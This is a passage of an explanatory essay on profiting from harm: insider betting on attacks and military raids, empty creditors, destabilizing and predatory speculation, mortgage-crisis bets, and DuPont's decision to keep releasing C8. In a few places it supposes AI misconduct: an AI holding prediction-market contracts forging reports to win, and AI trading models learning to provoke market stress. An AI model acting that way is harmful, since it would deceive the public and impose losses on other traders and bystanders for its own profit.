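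A similar dispute followed the attack on Israel by the Palestinian armed group Hamas on 7 October 2023. In *Trading on Terror?*, the law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts reported a surge before the attack in short selling of a New York-listed fund that tracks Israeli shares. Traders sold short an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares a day in September and more than 227,000 on 2 October, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*.

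Jackson and Mitts also reported heavy short selling of Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks. They first overstated the profits a hundredfold because they mistook prices in agorot for shekels, which are worth 100 times as much. They corrected the error but stood by the rest of the study, according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*.

The Israel Securities Authority, the country's market regulator, reviewed trading right after the attack and again when it received the study. It found nothing suspicious either time, as Globes' *ISA* reported. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange called the study inaccurate, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*.

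The regulator's finding is stronger evidence about Bank Leumi than the professors' inference, because the regulator could examine the trading in more detail. The finding is less decisive for the fund, which traded in New York. Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023) describes the regulator's review as covering trading in Israel. Few people trade the fund, so one large order placed for an ordinary reason could explain a one-day spike. The study does not establish that anyone profited from advance knowledge.

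### Prediction-market bets on military action

Prosecutors have much stronger evidence in two recent cases involving Polymarket. In April 2026, the US government charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, with betting on a raid he had helped to plan, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, Van Dyke staked about $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881.

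Most of the money came from one bet. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that he bought more than 436,000 contracts that Maduro would be removed by the end of January, and made over $404,000. Since each winning contract paid $1, he must have paid about 7 cents each on average. The price was low because other traders thought the removal unlikely, while he allegedly knew the plan.

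Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. He faces three counts under US commodities law, plus one count of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The maximum sentences add up to 60 years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps markets, also brought a civil case, its first for insider trading in event contracts.

Jury selection for the criminal trial began on 7 December 2026. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) calls it the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. The defence plans to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper.

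His lawyers have also disputed whether commodities law covers the contracts, which count as swaps only if they depend on an event with potential financial consequences. The CFTC said Maduro's removal could affect oil prices and Venezuelan bonds, while the defence called the contracts wagers on a geopolitical event, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. The judge in the criminal case refused to dismiss the charges on this ground.

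The other case concerns Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Prosecutors allege that an Israeli Air Force reservist attended a secret briefing, told a civilian acquaintance that the attack would probably take place that night, and suggested increasing their bet. The pair made $152,331 on three bets and had agreed to split it equally, according to JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* (2026). In February 2026, prosecutors charged both men with security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice. The state wants to confiscate the proceeds.

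In August, US authorities were preparing another case, against a serviceman suspected of making over $1 million from bets on US action against Iran and Venezuela, according to *WSJ* (2026), NEWSru.co.il's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a study by the non-profit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, looked for signs of wider insider trading in bets on outcomes priced as unlikely. Such bets won 52% of the time in military markets, while similar bets on political topics won about 14% of the time, according to Task & Purpose's *Military insiders may be betting on operations more than previously known*.

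Bets that look unlikely to win should usually lose, so a 52% success rate is hard to explain by luck alone. But one military operation can decide many bets at once, which makes a few lucky guesses look like a pattern. Some winners may also have followed public clues, such as ship and aircraft movements, more closely than other traders did.

In a later study, the group identified 152 accounts that had made about $8 million in war-related markets and showed signs of possible insider trading. Polymarket had already referred dozens of accounts to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

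Betting on a secret operation can cause harm even if the bettor cannot influence it. Gillison, who covered the later study for Reuters, writes that other traders copy accounts that seem to have inside information, and that this copying could alert a foreign enemy. The Israeli indictment alleges that the reservist's leak could have endangered aircrews.

No one in these cases is accused of starting a military operation to win a bet. Van Dyke helped plan the raid, but prosecutors do not claim that he caused it. An official who could choose the date of a raid would have more power to profit, because they could buy contracts on an unlikely date and then order the raid for that day.

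### Changing the outcome, or the report of it

The easiest event to control is often one's own behaviour. In February 2026, a prediction market offered contracts on whether the former US congressman George Santos would attend the State of the Union address, the president's annual speech to Congress. The CFTC found that Santos bought contracts, tried to move their prices by posting misleading statements about his plans, and sold at a profit. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) reports that he agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years. He did not admit wrongdoing.

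Nobody was hurt, but the same method could work with more serious events. A general could hint at an attack, wait for the price to rise and sell without attacking anyone.

Bettors can also try to change the record of an event that has already happened. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem without injuring anyone. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under Polymarket's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count, so Fabian's report could help decide who won.

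*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. People who had bet against a strike pressed Fabian to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. Another bettor offered a different journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

A man calling himself Haim then threatened Fabian and his family. Haim said Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000 and that they would spend at least that much to "finish" him. Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

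The bettors who threatened Fabian would have won if no missile had struck, so they had a financial reason to want peace that day. Once the missile had landed, the same bet gave them a reason to intimidate the reporter. An AI that held such contracts could have the same incentive to interfere with the reporting, since forging an email is far easier than starting or stopping a war.

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a new procedure for reviewing contracts tied to war, terrorism, assassination and some other activities. The procedure does not ban these contracts automatically, but the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that pay directly on war, terrorism or assassination. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that a contract can stay on the market if the agency does not issue an order before the review ends.

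The procedure applies to exchanges registered in the United States. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* notes that Polymarket's international platform does not require customers to identify themselves. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, had earlier dismissed the example of contracts on Maduro because no US exchange listed them. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (Szakonyi and Hornsby), from the same group, argues that investigations are too slow and that only outright bans on the most vulnerable markets would work. Such bans would have little effect on platforms that regulators cannot reach.

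### The empty creditor

A lender normally wants a borrower to survive. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black used the term "empty creditor" for a lender that keeps its legal rights over a borrower but has used credit default swaps to remove its financial interest in the borrower's survival. If the lender buys enough swaps, it can make more from a default than from a rescue.

Suppose a struggling company owes a lender $10 million. In a rescue, the lender would accept $8 million. In a default, it would recover 40% of the debt, or $4 million, and its swaps would pay 60% of the amount they cover.

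| Cover the lender has bought | Lender receives in a rescue | Lender receives in a default |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8m | $4m |
| $10 million | $8m | $10m |
| $30 million | $8m | $22m |

These figures leave out the cost of the swaps and assume that the rescue does not trigger a payout, as is usual when a US company reaches a voluntary deal with its lenders. With $30 million of cover, the lender would gain $14 million by blocking the rescue. It may have a legal right to do this, while most people who bet on a disaster have no legal right to help cause it.

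The American telecoms company Windstream accused the hedge fund Aurelius of acting on this incentive. In 2015, Windstream moved much of its network into a separate company and leased it back. Aurelius bought Windstream bonds and argued in 2017 that the deal had broken their terms. In February 2019, a federal judge agreed and awarded Aurelius about $310 million. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later and blamed Aurelius, which it said had sought to profit through credit default swaps.

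The judge's ruling means Aurelius had a valid legal claim, whatever its motive. Swap holdings are mostly private, so outsiders could not easily check how much Aurelius stood to gain from a default. But Windstream had been paying its debts, and a bondholder with no swaps would have had much less reason to press the claim.

Default insurance can also help borrowers. The economists Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke argued in 2011 that an insured lender is harder to pressure into accepting less than the borrower can afford to pay. Lenders may therefore offer larger loans. In Bolton and Oehmke's model, however, lenders buy too much insurance, and some businesses worth saving go bankrupt.

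### Insurable interest

In early eighteenth-century Britain, people could insure a ship they did not own and collect the money if it sank. Parliament banned this for British ships in 1745, complaining that such policies had led people to destroy ships and cargoes. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 then stopped people from insuring the lives of strangers, which had become a popular form of gambling.

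Under these laws, the buyer of a policy must have an insurable interest, meaning a stake in the ship or life insured. In most insurance against damage, the payout also cannot exceed the buyer's loss, so the buyer does not profit overall from the harm. A merchant who loses a £1,000 ship and collects £1,000 gains nothing from the sinking. Fraud is still possible if the merchant can insure the ship for more than it is worth, and full cover gives the merchant little reason to take care of it. Insurers therefore often make customers bear part of each loss.

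Most financial bets fall outside the rule because they pay whether or not the buyer has suffered a loss. A person can buy puts on a football club without owning any of its shares. In 1997, the English barrister Robin Potts argued on this basis that credit default swaps were not insurance. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stopped states from regulating swaps as insurance. Since 2012, however, the European Union has generally barred investors from buying default swaps on its members' government debt unless they have a related risk to protect against.

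A general requirement to own the asset would prevent many useful trades. An investor who suspects a company of fraud could not profit from exposing it, and a bank that sold someone insurance against a default could not easily pass on the risk. It would also be hard to decide who has a stake in a broad event such as a war, because an airline might lose more from the war than the owner of a bombed building.

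The owner of a fund could still impose a similar limit on an AI manager, for example by letting it buy puts only on shares the fund holds, up to their value. The manager could then use puts to offset losses on those shares in a war, but not to profit from their fall. The owner would need to set separate limits on oil and defence shares, which can gain from a war without the fund betting against anything.

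## Whether traders can profit by destabilizing a market

The Dortmund bomber attacked a bus to move a share price, but a large fund can move prices just by trading. Sharp price swings can ruin other funds and the banks that lend to them. In 1953, however, the economist Milton Friedman argued that speculators who make prices less stable generally lose money. If he was right, an AI that pursued only profit would usually have a reason to steady the markets it traded in.

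### Friedman's argument

Friedman, defending exchange rates that move freely, claimed that speculators can generally destabilize a currency only if, on average, they sell it when it is cheap and buy it when it is expensive (quoted in Hart and Kreps, *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, 1986).

Suppose wheat costs $8 a bushel after the harvest and $12 in spring, and a speculator trades enough to move the price by $1 each time:

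| | Price after harvest | Price in spring | Speculator's gain or loss per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | $8 | $12 | |
| Buys after harvest, sells in spring | $9 | $11 | +$2 |
| Sells short after harvest, buys back in spring | $7 | $13 | −$6 |

The speculator who narrows the gap between the two prices makes $2 a bushel, while the one who widens it loses $6 and will eventually run out of money.

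This works because wheat is reliably cheap in autumn and expensive in spring, and because everyone else trades as they would have anyway. Other economists have dropped these assumptions and found ways for traders to profit by making prices less stable.

### Buying on a false alarm

A price that is likely to rise isn't necessarily low. In Hart and Kreps's example, everyone is rational and has the same information, and 100 units of a crop reach the market in each period. Buyers normally pay $10 a unit, but in one period in a hundred, demand is so high that they pay $1,000. A warning always comes one period before the high demand, but nine warnings in ten are false.

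After a warning, speculators buy 50 units of the crop for $500. Two fifths spoils in storage, leaving 30 units. If the warning was right, they sell these for $30,000. If it was false, they usually sell them into a market that doesn't need them, the price drops to $9, and they get $270. The average payout is about $3,200, so the bet is a very good one even though it usually loses money.

Prices become less stable as a result. They still reach $1,000 as often as before, and now they also drop to $9 about 8% of the time. Hart and Kreps admit that they chose the numbers to make the point starkly. If buyers in a shortage would take only limited amounts at $1,000, the stored crop would lower the highest prices too. Hart and Kreps conclude only that speculation can destabilize prices.

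They also suggest something similar happens with rumours of war or famine, which are much more common than actual wars or famines. But unstable prices aren't always harmful. In the example, consumers gain because they sometimes pay $9 instead of $10, while whoever supplies the crop loses.

### Feeding a trend

Other traders may also react to a speculator's trades. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) considers investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Speculators who expect this can buy early, which raises the price and attracts these investors.

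Arnold and Brunner, in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, give a formula for the price in this model after good news:

> price = starting price + value of the news × α ÷ (α − β)

Here, investors who judge the share on its merits would buy α shares for each dollar it is underpriced, or sell α shares for each dollar it is overpriced. Trend followers buy β shares for each dollar the price has risen.

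Suppose a share starts at $100, the news adds $10 to its expected value, α is 2 and β is 1. The formula gives a price of $120. Trend followers see a rise of $20 and buy 20 shares, each worth only $110 on average, so they can expect to lose $200. The speculators and other investors who sold to them can expect to gain the same amount. Without speculators, the price would have risen to $110 only in the last round of trading, too late for trend followers to react.

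A small change to the model reverses this result. Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, add one more round of trading and assume that trend followers respond only to the latest price change:

| Highest price | Without speculators | With speculators |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $110 | $120 |
| One more round of trading | $115 | $110 |

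Trend followers now have time to push the price up to $115 if there are no speculators, but with speculators the price goes straight to $110. Trend followers still buy after that rise, but speculators can safely sell to them because they know they can buy the shares back at the same price in the next round.

Arnold and Brunner conclude that speculation is more likely to stabilize prices than to destabilize them. This conclusion depends on trend followers having short memories. If they keep buying long after a price has risen, speculators have more opportunity to exploit them.

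### Selling when a rival has to sell

Friedman's argument also assumes that traders can choose when to trade. A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell at once if its lender demands repayment. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) studies what happens when other large traders know that a fund has to sell.

In their example, two funds own eight shares each, and the price is $116. The price falls by $1 for each share a fund sells and rises by $1 for each share a fund buys. One fund gets into trouble and has to sell everything. The other wants to end up with ten shares. It can wait for the sale to finish before buying, or sell at the same time and buy back later.

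| | The healthy fund waits | The healthy fund sells too |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $108 | $100 |
| Troubled fund's receipts | $896 | $864 |
| Healthy fund's profit from selling eight shares and buying them back | $0 | $32 |
| Price once the healthy fund has ten shares | $110 | $110 |

The healthy fund sells at an average of $108 and buys back at an average of $104. It sells high and buys low, as Friedman said a profitable speculator would, yet it makes the price fall twice as far. It profits because the troubled fund's forced sale pushes the price down after the healthy fund sells and before it buys back. Its $32 profit comes entirely from the troubled fund, and long-term investors as a group neither gain nor lose.

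Large traders can also force a solvent fund to sell. Suppose the second fund has borrowed $850 against its eight shares, and its lender will make it sell if its wealth falls to $30. At $116 a share, its wealth is $78. A rival sells six shares at an average of $113, which lowers the price to $110 and the fund's wealth to exactly $30. The fund has to sell all its shares, which lowers the price to $102. The rival then buys its six shares back at an average of $105 and makes $48.

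If the fund had borrowed less, the rival would have had to buy back at the same average price it sold at, and would have made no profit. The attack is therefore profitable only if it forces the fund to sell.

Such a crisis can spread. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a case where one trader's loss leads to selling that ruins three others who would otherwise have survived. If such failures left banks unable to lend, a fight between funds could harm people outside the market.

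Predatory traders do less damage when there are more of them, because they compete to buy the shares back. If other traders have plenty of spare money, they buy from the troubled fund straight away and the price does not overshoot. A central bank can also remove the predators' profit by arranging a rescue before the forced sale.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite two possible cases. *Business Week* alleged that Goldman Sachs and others sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The official Brady Report on the 1987 share crash found that aggressive traders had sold because they expected other institutions' automatic selling programs to push prices down further. But frightened investors would also sell in these situations, so the selling alone does not show that anyone wanted to make the crisis worse.

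### Sterling in 1992

Whether speculators steady a currency may depend on why it is weak. In Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, a temporary change in the growth of the money supply leads speculators to buy the weak currency because they expect it to recover. If the change lasts, they sell it and make the exchange rate more volatile.

The pound's weakness in 1992 looked likely to last. Britain had joined the European exchange-rate mechanism (ERM) in 1990 and promised to keep the pound within a fixed range against the German mark. Germany kept its interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, so Britain had to keep its rates high too, even though it was in recession. Investors doubted that the government would put up with this for long.

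George Soros's Quantum Fund built up a short position in sterling of about $10 billion and reportedly made about $1 billion. The bet was unusually safe because the pound was already close to the bottom of its permitted range. If Britain had stayed in the Exchange Rate Mechanism, the pound might have risen by only about 1%, which would have cost the fund $100 million. A 10% fall would have earned it $1 billion, so before interest and fees, the bet would make money on average if the chance of such a devaluation was above one in eleven.

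On 16 September, later known as Black Wednesday, the government announced interest rate rises from 10% to 12% and then to 15%, but traders kept selling pounds, and Britain left the ERM that evening. The Herald reported that the Bank of England had sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September. Soros's position was equal to about a quarter of that, but it was small compared with the whole currency market, so the pound might well have fallen without him. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* puts worldwide trading at $880 billion a day, 39 times what Britain spent on Black Wednesday.

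Britain lost much less than it spent, because the Bank received pounds for its foreign currency and lost money only when those pounds fell in value. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* gives a net loss of about $4.91 billion on $22 billion of reserves. The Treasury's internal paper *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion as of February 1994, or about £57 per person. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that officials compared the actual reserves with what they would have been if the Bank had not intervened. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* put taxpayers' loss at £4 billion, a figure it also attributed to Treasury documents.

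People still disagree about whether the speculators harmed Britain. The IEA (2016), a free-market think tank, noted that most commentators saw Black Wednesday as a humiliation for the government and an indictment of its economic management. But an official letter written after the exit, the Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005), described devaluation as "a blessing in disguise". Budd defends the earlier policy in *Black Wednesday*, arguing that Britain could not have adopted its later, successful monetary arrangements without first being in the ERM.

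Later events mostly support the official who wrote the letter. The government cut interest rates to 6% by January 1993, the economy grew that year, and inflation stayed low. Taxpayers lost money mainly because the government kept buying pounds at a price it could not maintain. An earlier, voluntary devaluation would have avoided much of that loss.

The outcome was good, but Soros's fund would have made just as much money if leaving the ERM had ruined the economy, as long as the pound had fallen by the same amount.

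### Bets against American mortgages

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, American banks pooled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. They combined many of the riskier securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into slices. The bottom slice took the first losses and offered the highest return. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says the debt bubble grew partly because firms collectively mispriced the risk.

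The hedge fund manager John Paulson's firm made about $15 billion in 2007, largely from credit default swaps that paid out when mortgage securities failed. Buying such a swap does not make a homeowner miss a payment. If many people buy them, their price rises, which may even prompt lenders to be more careful.

The bets could still add to the damage. Banks created some CDOs, known as "synthetic" CDOs, entirely out of credit default swaps instead of home loans. Each one needed somebody to bet against it. These CDOs multiplied investors' losses when the same bad loans failed, even though they financed no extra houses.

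In 2007, Paulson's firm helped choose the securities behind Abacus 2007-AC1, a mortgage-linked investment sold by Goldman Sachs, and then bet against it. The investors lost about $1 billion, and Paulson's firm gained about as much. The SEC accused Goldman of misleading those investors about Paulson's role, and Goldman paid $550 million in 2010 to settle. The SEC did not charge Paulson.

The hedge fund Magnetar faced a more serious accusation. It bought the bottom slices of CDOs, which banks found hard to sell, while betting against higher slices. In *The Magnetar Trade* (2010), the news organization ProPublica reported that its purchases had helped banks create about $40 billion of CDOs, many of them when the market would otherwise have been slowing. People involved in the deals also said that Magnetar had pressed for riskier assets in the CDOs.

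Magnetar denied choosing the contents of CDOs or designing them to fail. It said its strategy was meant to make money whether or not the housing market fell, and that most of its bets were against CDOs it had not invested in.

A simplified version of the trade shows how both accounts of the strategy could be right. Suppose a fund buys a $10 million bottom slice, which earns it 20% a year, and pays 2% a year for $60 million of cover on higher slices.

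| | Housing market holds up for a year | Housing market collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom slice | +$2m | −$10m |
| Cover on higher slices | −$1.2m | +$60m |
| **Total** | **+$0.8m** | **+$50m** |

The fund makes money whether or not there is a collapse, but about sixty times as much if there is one. The income from the bottom slice pays for the cover, so the fund can afford to wait for a collapse.

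The imbalance was much greater in one actual deal. The SEC said that Magnetar helped select the assets in Squared CDO 2007-1, invested $8.9 million in it and held a short position of about $600 million. JPMorgan, which sold the CDO, paid $153.6 million in 2011 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC did not charge Magnetar. Its account of this one deal does not establish the fund's total exposure, but it weakens Magnetar's claim that it left the selection to others.

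It is harder to show that Magnetar caused lenders to make more bad mortgages. Where a CDO bought real mortgage securities, the extra demand would have made it easier for lenders to keep making risky loans. But another investor might have bought the bottom slices if Magnetar had not, perhaps at a lower price. The synthetic parts of the deals would have increased investors' losses without funding any new loans.

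Ordinary diversified investors lost heavily in 2008. The S&P 500 lost 37% that year, including dividends, so a $100 million index fund ended the year with $63 million. The index did not pass its October 2007 peak until 2013. But an investor who also held the mortgage trade in the table would have made $13 million overall, a $50 million gain minus the $37 million loss.

The official US inquiry into the crisis estimated that American households had lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth. Paulson's firm made about $1 for every $700 they lost. It did not cause most of those losses, but its profit shows that a trader can make billions from a crisis even when that is only a small fraction of the total losses.

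### Foreseeing a crisis, speeding it up and creating it

Someone who only foresees a crisis has no effect on whether it happens. Paulson's bets against existing mortgage securities were mostly of this kind.

Traders betting on a crisis can profit by speeding it up because waiting costs them money. Insuring $1 billion of debt against default at 2% a year costs $20 million annually, so a trader who makes the borrower default a year sooner saves that much. The borrower also has less time to recover. Selling by Soros and others probably made the pound fall sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner. An earlier crisis can be good for a country if the delay was doing damage, as it probably was in Britain.

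A trader creates a crisis if it would not have happened without the trader's actions. The rival that pushes a solvent fund into a forced sale does this. Abacus is a smaller example. Paulson's firm did not create the housing crash, but investors in Abacus could not have lost $1 billion on it if no one had bet against it.

These roles cannot be told apart by profit alone. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. If a model's sales sometimes forced a rival to sell, and the model made more money as a result, training it on profit would reinforce the behaviour. At the time, the Bank saw no sign that autonomous trading models were widely used.

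The Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI traders. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, this work could explore how to make the traders' objectives account for public policy. A fund's owner could also limit the AI's daily sales relative to normal trading. The AI could still bet on a crisis it foresaw, but its own sales would be less likely to cause one.

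## Companies that profit by leaving the damage to others

A factory that pours waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and the people downstream bear the harm. Unlike a trader who wants to profit from a crash, the factory doesn't have to bet on the harm to gain from it. Courts, regulators and customers may make the factory pay later. Whether the pollution is profitable depends on how likely that is, how much the factory would have to pay and how long it would take.

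### The expected penalty and delay

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an economic choice. A government can discourage it by making punishment more likely, which means spending more on police and courts, or by making punishment more severe. Adding delay to this comparison, a harmful act pays when

> gain > chance of punishment × penalty × (discount factor)<sup>years of delay</sup>

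The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives a dollar one year from now relative to a dollar today. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money has a discount factor of 1 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.93.

Suppose a company saves $10 million today by dumping waste and is certain to pay a $50 million fine for it:

| Years until the fine | Value of the fine today | Profit from dumping |
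|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0m | −$40.0m |
| 10 | $23.2m | −$13.2m |
| 20 | $10.7m | −$0.7m |
| 30 | $5.0m | +$5.0m |

The company could invest the $10 million at 8%, have about $100 million after 30 years, pay the $50 million fine and keep the rest. A court could remove this advantage by charging interest from the date of the harm. At 8%, the fine would grow to about $503 million after 30 years.

### What DuPont's managers knew

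For six decades, the American chemical company DuPont released perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a toxic chemical it called C8, while making the non-stick coating Teflon. By 2003, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the surrounding air, soil and water.

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents that DuPont had to hand over in lawsuits to work out whether its decision to pollute had been profitable. They chose DuPont partly because it had an excellent reputation and plenty of money for pollution control, so penalties should have deterred it if they deter any large company.

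The documents trace what people inside the company had learned by 1984:

- By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978, a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood.
- By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that C8 does not break down naturally and builds up in the body.
- In 1981, its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers. It found C8 in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities.
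- In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant. It contained C8.

The heads of DuPont's nine business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it with pollution controls, or keep using it without them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue without controls, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

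The documents do not prove that anyone knowingly decided to make people ill. The memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. The lawyer who later sued DuPont concluded that its chief executive had probably not known the worst facts. Other documents called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but this phrase is weak evidence of what the executives expected when they met, because Shapira and Zingales date it to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another.

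### The price of an incinerator

DuPont's best harmless alternative was to keep making Teflon and destroy the C8 in an incinerator. The memo estimated that the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

Shapira and Zingales converted each cost and benefit to its value in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
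| Harm to the health of people nearby | At least $369 million |
| Legal penalties paid from 1997 to 2017 | About $100 million |
| Incinerator | $18.8 million |

The health estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel linked to C8. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease each year. It counts medical bills and deaths, valuing each life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars, but leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of survivors. Even so, the harm was about 20 times the cost of preventing it.

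DuPont's known penalties totaled more than $1.1 billion. In 2005, it settled with local residents and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for about $474 million, including the cost of health research and medical monitoring. In 2017, it paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 personal lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discounted these sums to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt that year. The 2005 settlements were then worth about $66 million, and the larger 2017 settlement only about $31 million.

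The incinerator would have saved DuPont money only if

> chance of punishment × $100 million > $18.8 million

Polluting was therefore more profitable if the chance of punishment was below about 19%. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty was $10 million, so going without the incinerator saved DuPont about $9 million on average. The pollution did at least $369 million of harm to the people nearby.

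The 19% threshold depends on debatable assumptions. An incinerator installed in 1984 could not have removed the C8 that DuPont had been releasing since 1951. If it would have avoided only half the penalties, polluting was more profitable as long as the chance of punishment was below 38%. Using the long-term interest rate at the time, 13.5%, for the whole calculation raises the threshold to about 27%. But the calculation leaves out DuPont's legal fees and any business it lost, and including them would lower the threshold.

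### Why punishment seemed unlikely

No document records how likely the executives thought punishment was. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives' estimate must have been low, because the eventual penalties depended on a series of unlikely events.

The case began with the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Through a family connection, they found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look in DuPont's files. Bilott obtained frank emails that a DuPont lawyer had written before people realized courts could demand them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Bilott's team used $70 million from the residents' settlement to pay people $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 took part, which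 gave the science panel enough data to link C8 to disease.

If each of these four events had an even chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%. But any particular route to discovery seems unlikely in hindsight, and there were others, so the overall chance of discovery was higher. Someone at 3M had already reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator, and 3M publicly announced that it would stop making it. A different lawyer might have followed these leads, perhaps with less success.

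DuPont also made the damage less likely to be discovered. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about C8. In 1991, executives refused to pay for further research, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". When tests found more C8 in the area than its own limit of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the limit to 150.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also helped companies, because it let them keep using existing chemicals unless regulators had evidence of a substantial risk. Regulators relied mostly on the companies for that evidence. Heavier fines might not have solved this problem, because they also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. Shapira and Zingales prefer large rewards for employees who report pollution.

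Individual managers had even less to fear than the company. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the press did not connect the others with C8.

### Whether the newer settlements change the result

DuPont has since split up. In 2015, it moved the business that had used C8 into a new company, Chemours. Later reorganizations created a new DuPont and the seed and pesticide company Corteva. These companies have agreed to pay much more since 2023, mostly over the wider family of long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, to which C8 belongs:

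| Settlement | Amount | Pollution covered |
|---|---|---|
| US water systems, 2023 | $1.185 billion | Drinking water across the country |
| Ohio, 2023 | $110 million | Ohio River |
| New Jersey, 2025 | $875 million, plus up to $1.2 billion for clean-up | Four DuPont sites in New Jersey |
| US government, June 2026 | More than $450 million | Plants in West Virginia, North Carolina and New Jersey |
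| North Carolina, September 2026 | $455 million | Mainly the Fayetteville plant |

Corteva reported the deal with the water systems, which a judge approved in February 2024. The deal excludes personal injury and state claims, according to ASDWA's *Judge Approves Settlement Requiring DuPont, Chemours, and Corteva to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2024). The Ohio figure comes from Expert Institute, and the New Jersey figure comes from E&E News' *New Jersey announces $2B forever chemical deal with DuPont companies*. A judge approved the New Jersey deal on 7 August 2026, according to Taft's *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B in New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026).

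The federal settlement is with Chemours alone and leaves DuPont's own liability open. Only $22.5 million of it is a penalty, and most of the rest goes to clean drinking water and pollution controls, according to the Justice Department's *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS*.

Most of this money has little to do with the decision in 1984. An incinerator in West Virginia would not have cleaned up New Jersey, and the dispute in North Carolina centres on GenX, the chemical that replaced C8. But the totals are large enough to check. The table below discounts every payment at 9.8% and treats each settlement as paid all at once, which overstates its value. The last row also includes almost $1.2 billion that Chemours had already spent in North Carolina under a 2019 order.

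| Penalties counted | Value in 1984 | Polluting pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | About $100 million | 19% |
| Also Ohio and the whole federal settlement | About $112 million | 17% |
| Also all the others | About $240 million | 8% |

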